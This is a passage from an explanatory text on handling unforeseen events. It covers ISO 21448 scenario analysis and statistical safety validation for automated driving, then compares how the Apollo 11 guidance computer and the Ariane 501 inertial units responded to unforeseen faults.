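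Foreseeable misuse can also be a triggering condition. A driver might switch on a motorway function in a town, where the car fails to react to a stop sign. Deliberate attacks fall under a different standard.

### The four areas

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort scenarios into four areas by whether anyone has identified them and whether they are hazardous for the particular vehicle. Each area requires different work.

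| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Test that the vehicle really does cope | Reduce the risk until it is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | No harm results, so there is little to do | Search for these scenarios and estimate the risk from the rest |

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on analysing such errors in automated driving, describes the process. Developers first specify the vehicle and its operational design domain, identify hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for weaknesses and triggering conditions and estimate how often each would lead to a hazard. If the risk is too high, they modify the system and repeat these steps. Otherwise they test it against the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and evaluate the remaining risk before release. After release they monitor for new problems and restart the process if they find any.

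Developers can shrink the known hazardous area by improving the system, restricting its use (for instance to lower speeds), or handing control to a person. To shrink the unknown hazardous area, they have to discover what is in it, which they can do by driving long distances, varying the features of a simulated scenario at random, or studying reports from cars already on the road. Each discovery adds to the list of known hazards, but the car becomes no safer until somebody acts on the discovery.

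"Known" has a weaker meaning in ISO 21448 than in Beggs and Tucker's definition of a known unknown, which also requires software for the event. If the developers discussed a danger but wrote no handler for it, it is a known hazardous scenario under the standard, a case Beggs and Tucker left unnamed. The four areas describe only what the developers know, and a car in traffic receives no signal when it passes from a known scenario into an unknown one.

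### One road sign, from unknown to handled

Suppose a carmaker sells a car with the braking weakness in ISO's example. It appears only at large reflective signs on the outside of a bend when the sun is low. Nobody at the company has noticed this combination, so the scenario is unknown and hazardous.

A car brakes hard although the road ahead is empty, and the driver behind only just stops in time. The braking software flags no anomaly, because it has detected a vehicle with high confidence and run the correct handler for one. Evidence of the error comes from the car's own driver, who presses the accelerator to override the brakes, and from a recording that shows no vehicle ahead.

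The carmaker's engineers now have one strange recording and must decide whether it was a fluke. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes a method that adds a new triggering condition to the model when the known ones do not explain a pattern of failures. According to the paper, a rare scene may also be due to pure chance in the data. The engineers therefore search their other recordings. They find six more cases with signs and low sun and reproduce the error in simulation, so the scenario now counts as known and hazardous.

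They estimate that it would happen once every 200,000 miles, which is more often than their acceptance criterion allows. Their remedy is to have the car check the supposed vehicle's position against a map and brake hard only if that position is in the car's own lane. They then test the new version with signs on bends and with real stationary vehicles, since a car that ignored broken-down lorries as well as signs would be worse than before. If it passes, the scenario moves to the known, non-hazardous area and is now, in Beggs and Tucker's terms, a known unknown.

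The remedy may also have introduced a new unknown hazardous scenario. If roadworks have shifted the lane and the map is out of date, the software may place a real stationary lorry outside the lane and fail to brake hard. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), which summarises the standard's requirements, developers may have to re-evaluate the risk when they find a new hazard or triggering condition, or when assumptions about the surroundings or the traffic rules change.

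### The rule of three

Before release, the developers must also show, "with sufficient confidence", that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They therefore have to estimate the risk from scenarios nobody has identified. One approach is to count harmful events regardless of cause. If a fleet drives a long way without a crash, unknown scenarios cannot be causing crashes very often.

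Let p be the chance of a crash in any one mile, and assume that p stays the same and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

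By the statistical rule of three, 30,000 miles without a crash supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that crashes happen less than once per 10,000 miles on average. The true rate may be far lower, but 30,000 miles is too few to establish that.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

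Kalra and Paddock also calculated that if the cars' death rate were the same as the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Less severe outcomes are much easier to study. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no worse.

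Waymo's robotaxis had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by the end of December 2025. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is still above the rate for human drivers. A company that estimates its death rate this way finds out about deaths only after it has put the cars into service on a large scale.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how developers can sometimes reduce the test miles they need by splitting the rate of a rare failure into two parts. They estimate how often the triggering condition occurs and how often the system fails when it does, then multiply the two. Suppose that a vehicle encounters a reflective sign on a bend with a low sun once in 1,000 miles. To show fewer than one failure in 100 million miles, the developers must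 show that the system fails at fewer than one in 100,000 such signs. By the rule of three, this takes 300,000 encounters, many of which they could simulate, instead of 300 million miles of driving. They would have to show that the simulated signs are equivalent to real ones. The method works only for known hazardous scenarios, because developers must first identify the triggering condition.

### Types seen only once

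Developers can estimate the chance that the next event will be of a type never seen before by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. A low crash rate does not show how much the engineers have yet to discover, because safety drivers might be preventing crashes in situations nobody had listed.

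The reasoning is that in a randomly ordered log, any event is equally likely to be the last entry. That entry was new when it arrived if its type appears nowhere else in the log, so the chance that it was new equals the share of entries whose type appears only once. *Forking* (2026), a paper on how language models overfit, states the exact version in an appendix. The expected share of n + 1 draws whose type appears only once equals the expected total probability of all types still unseen after n draws. With thousands of events, the difference between n and n + 1 does not matter.

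Suppose a company has logged 5,000 interventions, meaning occasions when a safety driver took over from the software. Its analysts sort them by cause and find 40 causes that occur only once, among them a loose horse and a film crew's fake traffic light. They can estimate that 40 ÷ 5,000, or 0.8%, of future interventions will have a cause not yet in the log, without knowing how many causes exist in total. If the fleet has 250 interventions a week, the analysts should expect two new causes a week.

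If every observed cause had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three can then provide an upper limit. If the analysts fix their list of causes and the next 5,000 interventions all fit it, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 5,000 interventions, or 0.06%, have a cause outside the list.

Neither calculation includes errors that nobody noticed. If the software misreads a sign and the safety driver does not intervene, the log has no entry. The estimate therefore applies only to the next *recorded* surprise, and Beggs and Tucker's exceptions have the same limit.

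### Counting scenarios in driving data

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, used a related method to decide when a company can stop collecting driving data. They treated scenario types such as "cut-in" and "lane change" like football stickers collected one packet at a time. They added an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen frequency to the known types, then simulated how many scenarios a company must record to have a 95% chance of seeing every type at least once. If the company records more than that and finds no new type, it can treat its list as complete for types at least as common as the imaginary one.

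*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network grouped three-second stretches of traffic into categories, and the researchers varied how many categories it could use. The table gives the number of recorded scenarios needed, with the rule of three for comparison.

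| Categories | New type: 1 in 1,000 | New type: 1 in 10,000 | New type: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Hauer and colleagues, 15 invented types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

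Hauer and colleagues' numbers stay close to the rule of three because the imaginary type is much rarer than the 15 others, so the wait for it accounts for nearly all of the total. Roßberg and colleagues' finer lists need about ten times as many recordings in the first column because they contain known categories rarer than one in 1,000, and the company has to wait for these too.

The network trained on 9,841 scenarios. For a new type with a frequency of one in 1,000, that is more than enough with 64 categories and far too few with 128. Whether the same recordings count as complete therefore depends on how finely they are divided. Roßberg and colleagues point out that very broad categories may group unlike scenarios together, and that there is no reliable way yet to choose the right number. They had also balanced their data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane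 were about equally common. The frequencies in the calculation are therefore not those of an ordinary motorway.

The same thing happens outside driving. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) analysed 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking. Sorted by activity alone, the recordings fell into 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78, so the average state had far fewer examples. Under a still finer division, about 95% of activity fell into states with fewer than five examples.

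In his thesis with the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, Celin (2019) used biologists' methods for estimating the number of species in an area to estimate how many classes of scenario exist, including those not yet in the database. Unlike Hauer and colleagues' method, these do not require an assumed frequency for the undiscovered class. Celin still had to define a class, and he did so partly by dividing the road around the car into zones and noting which ones held other vehicles, so a mattress on the carriageway would not create a new class.

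*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) instead checks whether a database has examples for tags such as particular road layouts. Roßberg and colleagues object that tags chosen in advance cannot reveal a scenario that none of them describes.

### Rare events that are common together

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated-vehicle safety, has long argued that the search for unknown scenarios may never come close to finishing. He and Michael Wagner make this case in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). They accept that developers can, in principle, avoid billions of test miles by finding triggering events and fixing them one at a time. But triggering events may have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of them come from a huge number of types that are each very rare. Finding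 enough of these types may then cost too much, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

Two hypothetical cars each run into a hazardous scenario once in 100,000 miles. The first car's hazards come from 10 types of scenario, each occurring once in a million miles. After 10 million test miles, the developers will almost certainly have met all 10 and can fix them. The second car's hazards come from 10,000 types, each occurring once in a billion miles. Ten million test miles will produce about 100 hazardous events, nearly all of different types. If the developers fix every one, about 9,900 types remain and the hazard rate falls by about 1%.

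The rule of three cannot distinguish these cars at the start of testing, because their event rates are the same, but the Good-Turing estimate can. The second car's log has about 99 one-off types in 100 events, so the chance that its next hazardous event will be new is about 99%. For the first car, if the developers log events without fixing them, nearly every type will appear several times and the estimate will be close to zero. The estimate therefore still works with a heavy tail, provided that the analysts keep the types separate. If they file a mattress, a ladder and a loose horse under "obstacle", the estimate will be too low, because different rare events will be counted as repeats of one type.

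If the rare events a car encounters follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a thousand more handlers for specific events would make little difference. A general response, such as slowing down, would help more. Koopman and Wagner also consider it essential to improve the system repeatedly during development and monitor it after release.

### When the record stops being a guide

Both estimates assume that future driving will resemble the record. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes an exchange on a system-safety mailing list in which Lorenzo Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and explains that the calculation assumes the system and the way people use it, including the surroundings and the pattern of driving, stay the same.

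A software update violates the condition because it changes the system. Strictly, a company that changes its braking software after 100 million clean miles must start again from zero. In practice, engineers would keep some of the old evidence, but they need to justify how much, and the rule of three offers no way to do that. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) discusses methods that combine test results with prior knowledge, and calls the choice of suitable prior assumptions for automated vehicles an open problem. It also questions whether test scenarios are independent and whether the chance of failure stays constant.

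A move to a new city also breaks the condition, because it changes where the cars drive. If the company with 5,000 interventions gathered them all in Phoenix, its 0.8% applies to Phoenix and can't be used to predict how often snowploughs or trams will produce something new in Boston. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists changes that can have the same effect without a move, such as more rain or fog than the designers expected, or a sensor mounting that wears and starts to vibrate.

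The Good-Turing estimate also does not account for severity. Of the 40 causes seen once, 39 may be harmless and one may be lethal. Pal and colleagues define a version of their measure that weights each state by its consequences. The symmetry argument still works with weights, so an analyst could give each of the 40 causes a severity score, add up the scores and divide by 5,000. But the result would depend almost entirely on the one lethal cause. If that cause had happened not to occur during the record, the estimate would have been far lower even though the danger was the same.

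### The standard's revision and the law

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 replaced a 2019 version and added a chapter on what to do once the cars are in use. ISO marked the standard for revision on 14 October 2025, and the second edition entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The 2022 text remains the published standard.

Legislators differ in how far their rules cover unknown events. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, an active system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This rule does not cover collisions that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, so protection against them has to come from other duties, such as monitoring and reporting.

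The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative target of one death from any cause per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this from driving alone, which would take Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars about 34 years. *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023), written while the European Commission was drafting its rules, describes proving that the remaining risk is low enough as one of the main challenges for manufacturers.

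Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard covers unforeseen events without listing them, because an investigator can ask afterwards whether a careful driver would have coped.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road-safety agency has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, notes that companies do not have to report how many miles they drive or whether a human driver was on board. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but outsiders cannot apply the rule of three to a company that does not, because they don't know n, the number of miles driven.

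## Apollo 11 and Ariane 501: two default responses to an unforeseen fault

Statistics can suggest how often a machine will meet something new, but its designers must still decide what it will do when that happens. On two space flights, computers met faults for which they had no specific handler, and each fell back on a general rule that engineers had written with other problems in mind, with very different results. In July 1969, the computer guiding Apollo 11's lunar module down to the Moon ran out of working storage five times. It restarted each time, and the astronauts landed. In June 1996, two navigation computers on the first Ariane 5 rocket each tried to store a number that was too large and then shut down. The rocket broke up 39 seconds after its main engine ignited.

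### How the lunar module's computer shared its time

*Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) describes the software, which Eyles helped write at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory. The computer had one processor and about 2,000 words of rewritable memory. Programmers divided its work into jobs, each with a priority. A program called the Executive always ran the job with the highest priority and suspended the others.

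A suspended job needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results. The Executive therefore gave every job one of eight small blocks of memory, called core sets. Jobs that worked with vectors and matrices also needed one of five larger blocks, called VAC areas (for "vector accumulator"). A job kept its blocks until it finished.

Hal Laning designed this scheme in the mid-1960s. The alternative, giving each function a fixed slice of time, breaks down as soon as one function overruns.

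The main job during the landing was SERVICER. Every two seconds, a short routine read the accelerometers and scheduled a new SERVICER job, which updated the position and velocity, calculated the guidance, adjusted the throttle and attitude, and refreshed the displays. SERVICER was by far the longest job and had the lowest priority, so it ran only in the time the other jobs left free.

The programmers knew that processor time would be tight. George Cherry, the software's director, described their precaution in the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969), a letter he sent to NASA two weeks after the landing. They simulated every source of load they knew about, added an imaginary drain from an unknown source, and adjusted the software until it could lose about 10% of its processor time without raising an alarm. They had to decide how large a drain the software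 should tolerate, but they didn't have to predict what would cause it.

### Where the processor time went

The real drain came from the rendezvous radar, which the lunar module needed to find the command module in orbit. The crew switched it on before the descent, as the checklist required. According to Eyles, this was only to warm it up in case they had to abort and fly back.

Two electronic units supplied signals of 800 cycles a second to the radar's angle-measuring circuits. The interface specification required the signals to have the same frequency but did not require them to be in phase. The offset between them was random because it depended on when the computer began sending a synchronising signal. With the radar switch in either of the two positions that gave control to the crew, a bad offset produced readings that matched no possible antenna angle. The interface electronics responded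 by sending correction pulses almost constantly at their maximum rate, 6,400 a second for each of the antenna's two angles.

Each pulse cost the processor one memory cycle of 11.7 microseconds:

2 × 6,400 × 0.0000117 ≈ 0.15 seconds in every second, or 15%

At the time, the programmers assumed a loss of about 13%, which also fitted what they had seen. Eyles explains that the switch's automatic and "slew" positions had the same effect, although a note in NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal* attributes the alarms to Neil Armstrong's moving it from automatic to slew about two and a half minutes after ignition.

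In the first part of the descent, the computer had more than 15% of its time to spare. Processing data from a separate landing radar reduced this to perhaps 13%. Buzz Aldrin then asked for an extra display comparing the radar's altitude with the computer's own estimate, which left 10% or less. With a margin of 10% and a drain of 15%, the computer fell behind by about a tenth of a second in every two-second cycle.

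Each new SERVICER now arrived before the previous one had finished. The unfinished copies kept their blocks of memory, and after several cycles the Executive had none left to allocate. It raised alarm 1202 if it could not find a core set and alarm 1201 if it could not find a VAC area.

### The restart, step by step

About a year before the flight, the programmers had received a request to write landing software that would carry on even if someone turned the computer off and on again. The main worry was a hardware fault such as a brief loss of power. They called the result restart protection, and they also let the software start the same procedure whenever it reached a point from which it could not continue. An overload set off the following steps:

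1. The Executive lit the program alarm light, stored the alarm code and passed control to a routine called BAILOUT.
2. The software stopped every job and emptied the queue, which removed the unfinished copies of SERVICER and freed their memory.
3. It looked up tables in which the protected jobs had recorded their progress, and resumed each of them from its last recorded point. Where there were several copies of a job, it resumed only the most recent.
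4. It did not bring back anything that the programmers had left unprotected, such as Aldrin's extra display. He could request the display again if he wanted it.

The recorded points had to be placed so that repeating work after a restart would not change the result. Suppose a job has to add 1 to a stored count of 4. If a restart comes just after the addition and the job repeats it, the count will be 6 instead of 5. The programmers therefore had the job calculate the new value, 5, in a separate place, record its progress, and only then copy the 5 into the count. If a restart made the job repeat the copy, the count would still be 5.

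In *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*, Adler (1998), who worked on the software with Eyles, compares this restart to a personal computer that reboots and returns to a half-written message with the text intact, but doesn't resume playing a CD.

The Executive could instead have killed the waiting job with the lowest priority. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory rejected this because a low-priority job may still be crucial. SERVICER, for example, had the lowest priority but was steering the spacecraft. The Executive used priority only to decide which jobs had to wait, and the restart tables determined which jobs survived a restart.

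The programmers could write those tables without listing possible faults. They only had to list the essential jobs, which they could do because they had written the jobs themselves. The method still depended on human foresight, and Cherry's letter calls it a "two-edged sword" because a programmer might forget to protect a job that the landing needed.

### Five alarms in under five minutes

The table combines the times in Cherry's letter, which are approximate, with Eyles's explanation of what each restart achieved.

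| Seconds after ignition | Alarm | Phase | Effect of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 | 1202 | Braking | Cleared the backlog and dropped Aldrin's display |
| 358 | 1202 | Braking | Dropped the display again after he had re-entered it |
| 552 | 1201 | Approach | Cleared the backlog but found no load to drop |
| 578 | 1202 | Approach | Same |
| 594 | 1202 | Approach | Same |

Both braking-phase alarms came 12 seconds, or six guidance cycles, after Aldrin called up the display. He reported that the alarm seemed to come up when the display was on. In this phase, the restart fixed the problem because it cleared the display, and without the display the computer could almost keep up.

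In the approach phase, the software also had to let the crew move the landing site, and the essential jobs alone left a margin of less than 10%. A restart could empty the queue, but it began to fill again at once. Tillman reproduced the alarms in a laboratory the following month. *Simulating the RR-CDU Interface* (Tillman, 1969) suggests that the landing continued because each restart threw away a little work, which had roughly the same effect as occasionally lengthening the two-second guidance cycle. Tillman could not say how large an overload the restarts could have handled.

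About nine seconds after the last alarm, Armstrong took control of the module's attitude, and he soon switched to a landing program that gave the computer less to do. He flew for more than two minutes without another alarm, though one could have occurred, as it did in that final phase of Tillman's simulation.

The alarms also distracted the crew. Armstrong said afterwards that they would normally have been studying the landing site at this point, but were instead looking inside the cabin and trying to keep the machine flying. A default response that keeps a machine running may still distract its operators at a critical moment.

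### The rehearsal

The restarts kept the computer running, but Mission Control could still have ordered an abort. In a 1999 interview for the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project, flight director Gene Kranz described how his team had nearly learned the wrong response. Near the end of their training, simulation supervisor Richard Koos set off a series of computer alarms that the controllers had never studied. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, decided they had to abort.

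Koos told them afterwards that they should have continued. He thought they should have checked whether guidance, navigation and the control jets were still working, and considered aborting only if something else was also wrong. Kranz told Bales to write rules for every program alarm, and the team spent another day practising them.

Hersch, in *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)*, dates the mistaken abort to 5 July 1969, 11 days before launch, and identifies the alarm as a 1201. Pearlman (2016), in *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms*, says it was a 1202. Jack Garman, a young NASA software specialist who had helped devise the simulated faults, then wrote out the possible alarms by hand and slid the list under the glass on his console. The rule for a 1202 was to continue as long as it did not recur too often and, according to Eyles, the spacecraft was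 still on course.

During the real landing, Houston gave the "go" about half a minute after the first alarm. When the code changed to 1201, Garman shouted "Same type!" and the controllers again told the crew to continue. Pearlman quotes Garman as saying that if Bales had called an abort, "they might well have aborted".

Nobody making these decisions knew what was causing the alarms. In Hack the Moon (2019), a designer of the descent guidance recalls that his colleagues could not tell whether the fault was minor or "a prelude to disaster". Koos's test worked anyway because it depended on the state of the spacecraft's functions. George Silver, a guidance expert who was watching the landing on television at home, identified the cause because he remembered a similar case from tests of the first lunar module. His explanation reached Houston the next morning, less than an hour before the astronauts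 were due to lift off from the Moon.

### Ariane 501: a number that did not fit

This account of the rocket's failure comes from the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Ariane 5 tracked its attitude and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup. The main computer steered by swivelling the engine nozzles according to the active unit's data, and would switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

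The units and their software were almost the same as on Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. This calculation worked only while the rocket was standing still, so its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode.

The feature dated from Ariane 4, where it let the launch team restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it. The board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

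The alignment code calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which was related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It held this value as a 64-bit floating-point number, then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as Ariane 4's, and the value soon went outside this range.

| Seconds after main-engine ignition | Event |
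|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, and the alignment code's 50 seconds begin |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The conversion fails in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The conversion fails in the active unit, which also shuts down |
| Between 37 and 39 | The nozzles swing to their extreme positions and the rocket veers off course |
| About 39 | The rocket starts to break up and its self-destruct system fires |
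| 47 | The alignment code would have stopped running |

Had the value stayed within range for another ten seconds or so, the fault would have done no harm.

### Why the conversion had no protection

The engineers had looked for this kind of error by analysing every operation that could cause an exception (a signal that the software cannot complete an instruction). They found seven variables that might not fit when converted. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these values were either physically constrained or well below the limit.

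Ariane's engineers did not protect all seven variables because they had set a target of 80% for the computer's maximum workload. Apollo's programmers had also kept some processor time in reserve to handle unexpected events, but on Ariane the effort to preserve spare capacity led engineers to leave out a check that would have caught one.

The reasoning about the horizontal bias held for Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test that reasoning. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier did not test the unit against that trajectory. The source code contained no explanation of why the three variables lacked protection, which made it hard for an outside reviewer to question the decision.

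Later tests also missed the error. Engineers simulated the complete flight many times, but they used software models in place of the real inertial units. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered them already proven. The board concluded that including the real units could have exposed the fault.

### Why both units shut down

For every exception, the specification required the unit to report the failure on the data bus, store the details in permanent memory and shut down its processor. The board traced this rule to the Ariane programme's culture of considering only random hardware failures.

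The rule makes sense for a random hardware failure. If a chip breaks, nobody should trust what the unit sends next, and the backup is very unlikely to have broken at the same moment. If each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a failure during a flight, and the failures are independent, both will fail on about one flight in a million.

A software error breaks the assumption that the units fail independently. Both ran the same code on almost the same measurements, so a value too large for one was too large for the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The backup gave no protection, and stopped about a twentieth of a second before the active unit. In the board's words, the rule switched off "two still healthy critical units".

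When the active unit failed, the main computer could not switch to the backup. It kept reading the active unit's output, which was now a diagnostic pattern about the failure. The main computer processed this pattern as flight data, calculated that the rocket had turned sharply, and commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not happened. This correction turned the rocket more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage.

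### The assumptions behind the two rules

Apollo's programmers wrote their rule for a computer that was basically sound but had lost its place in the program or was overloaded. Clearing the queue and resuming the essential jobs suits that situation. Ariane's engineers wrote theirs for a broken unit with a working replacement. Both rules were general enough to run when an unforeseen fault occurred, but even a general rule depends on a guess about the kind of fault. The Apollo programmers' guess was close, although they had been thinking mainly of hardware glitches and had not foreseen a runaway radar interface.

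The rules also differed in how much they discarded. On Apollo, the software dropped a display and kept the guidance running. On Ariane, an error in the alignment calculation, which the rocket no longer needed, stopped the processor that supplied its attitude data. If the software had stopped only that calculation, the rocket would have kept every function it was using. The board recommended confining exceptions to the task in which they occur, wherever technically feasible.

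Ariane's engineers could not simply have copied Apollo's restart. The lunar module's gyroscopes kept a small platform pointing in a fixed direction, so the spacecraft had a reference for its attitude while the computer restarted. Ariane's units had no such platform and calculated the attitude in their own processors. According to the board, a restart was not feasible because the attitude was too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

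The two responses were also tested differently. The simulator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a button that forced the computer to restart, and Eyles and his colleagues sometimes pressed it at random moments to look for bugs. Once the restart protection worked, the simulated flights continued without interruption. This let them test the response without predicting what would trigger it. Nobody tested Ariane's shutdown rule in a comparable way, by simulating a flight in which both units met the same software error.

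A shutdown rule in Apollo's software had also gone wrong. In January 1968, during an uncrewed test of the first lunar module, a routine that checked the engine's thrust found it too low and switched the engine off. The engine was only slow to start, because engineers had decided shortly before the flight to open a fuel valve later than usual. Nobody told the programmers, who could easily have made the routine wait longer. Controllers on the ground took over and achieved the main objectives.

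### Shutting down or sending doubtful data

The board recommended that engineers not allow any sensor to stop sending "best effort data". One objection is that wrong data can be worse than no data. Ariane seems to support this, since the rocket broke up after its main computer acted on numbers that were not measurements.

But those numbers described a software error, not the rocket's attitude. The gyroscopes and accelerometers were still working, and the board thought the units' computers could have kept providing their best estimates of attitude. Those estimates would probably have been as good as they were a moment earlier. Ariane 4 rockets had flown with the same alignment code running after lift-off, when it served no purpose, and it had not caused a failure of this kind.

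The objection is stronger when the measurement itself is wrong, as it clearly was with the Apollo radar. The radar's interface received contradictory signals and continuously turned them into thousands of meaningless pulses a second, which overloaded the computer. For later flights, the programmers had the computer check the radar switch. If the switch did not give the computer control of the radar, the software stopped the pulses by holding the interface's counters at zero.

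This only appears to contradict the board's advice, because the Apollo computer had no use for the rendezvous radar during the descent, whereas Ariane could not fly without its attitude data. The board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment code immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight that the flight does not need, and it covers the Apollo case quite well.

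For data that a vehicle does need, Apollo's landing radar is a better model than either silence or blind trust. The software checked whether the radar's readings were reasonable and did not use them until the crew and ground controllers approved them. In the first comparison, the radar's altitude and the computer's differed by about 2,900 feet. This was within the error controllers expected, so they accepted the radar data, and the software gradually blended it into its own estimate.

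A warning attached to doubtful data would help only if the receiving computer could respond sensibly to it. Ariane's specification already required a unit to report its own failure, and the main computer's response was to switch to the other unit. Once both units had failed, the main computer might have held the nozzles steady for a moment, but a rocket cannot fly for long without attitude data.

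Apollo's approach of carrying on after a fault had a similar danger, which the programmers discovered only after the landing. Allan Klumpp, who designed the landing guidance equations, found that an overload could interrupt a SERVICER while it was issuing attitude commands. If no restart cleared it away, the interrupted copy might resume later and send the autopilot outdated commands, which could have turned the spacecraft the wrong way, as false data did to Ariane. Klumpp's remedy, ready in time for Apollo 13, was to drop an entire SERVICER occasionally so the computer could catch up.

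### A fault that raised no alarm

Both default responses ran because the software detected a symptom, either a shortage of memory or a number that was too large. Apollo 11 also had a fault that produced no such symptom. The programmers had a document stating that the descent engine took 0.3 seconds to respond to the throttle, but Eyles allowed for only 0.2 seconds because his simulations looked steady enough at that value. The manufacturer had since improved the engine, and the true delay was about 0.075 seconds.

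The software was therefore overcorrecting, and the thrust swung up and down during the final descent but remained barely stable. Klumpp's later analysis showed that if Eyles had used the documented figure, the swings would have grown until the engine jumped between minimum and maximum thrust. Eyles believes that an abort would then have been inevitable, and that Mission Control would have blamed the unrelated 1202 alarms. The restarts could not have helped, because the computer was carrying out its instructions correctly with a wrong number.

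### Who already knew

People in both programmes knew more about these faults than the word "unforeseen" suggests. Ariane's engineers had considered the conversion that failed and judged it safe. The failure does not fit Beggs and Tucker's definition of an unknown unknown very well, because the designers had thought of the event. It is not a known unknown either, because they did not expect it and wrote no specific handler for it, and the shutdown rule was a general response.

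The Ariane 501 fault is closer to what Simpson calls an unknown known, meaning knowledge and assumptions that an organisation has but does not recognise. Some people in the programme knew the trajectory, and others knew which variables lacked protection. Comparing the two would have revealed the problem, but the partners had made that less likely by agreeing to keep the trajectory out of the specification.

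Apollo's radar fault has the same history. Engineers had noticed the mismatched signals while testing the first lunar module at the launch site, and they documented the problem but did not correct it. Many other people knew what a 15% loss of processor time would do to the landing software. Cherry wrote in the letter that the two groups "never got together on the subject."

Engineers could also have removed the weakness without knowing about the radar. According to Tillman, the laboratory proposed in November 1968 to let the guidance cycle lengthen whenever the computer was busy, but the proposal was rejected in January 1969. The programmers later got a version working that withstood very large losses of processor time, but it never flew.

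After the landing, the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory planned "what if" sessions between hardware and software staff. It also asked hardware specialists to review the crew's checklist, a check that could have prevented the alarms. Twenty-seven years later, the Ariane board asked for a review of every assumption the flight software made about the values it would receive. Such reviews can bring together facts that different people hold, but a large project has too many facts for anyone to compare them all. The Apollo programmers' 10% allowance and restart tables were useful because they did not depend on the right two people meeting before the launch.

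## A six-legged robot that adapts to damage nobody listed

Apollo 11's restart worked because the spacecraft was intact and its guidance program was still the right one to run. A walking robot that loses a leg can't recover by restarting, because its old gait no longer moves it properly. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in Nature in 2015) showed that such a robot can find a new gait by trial and error in about a minute, without a plan for that injury.

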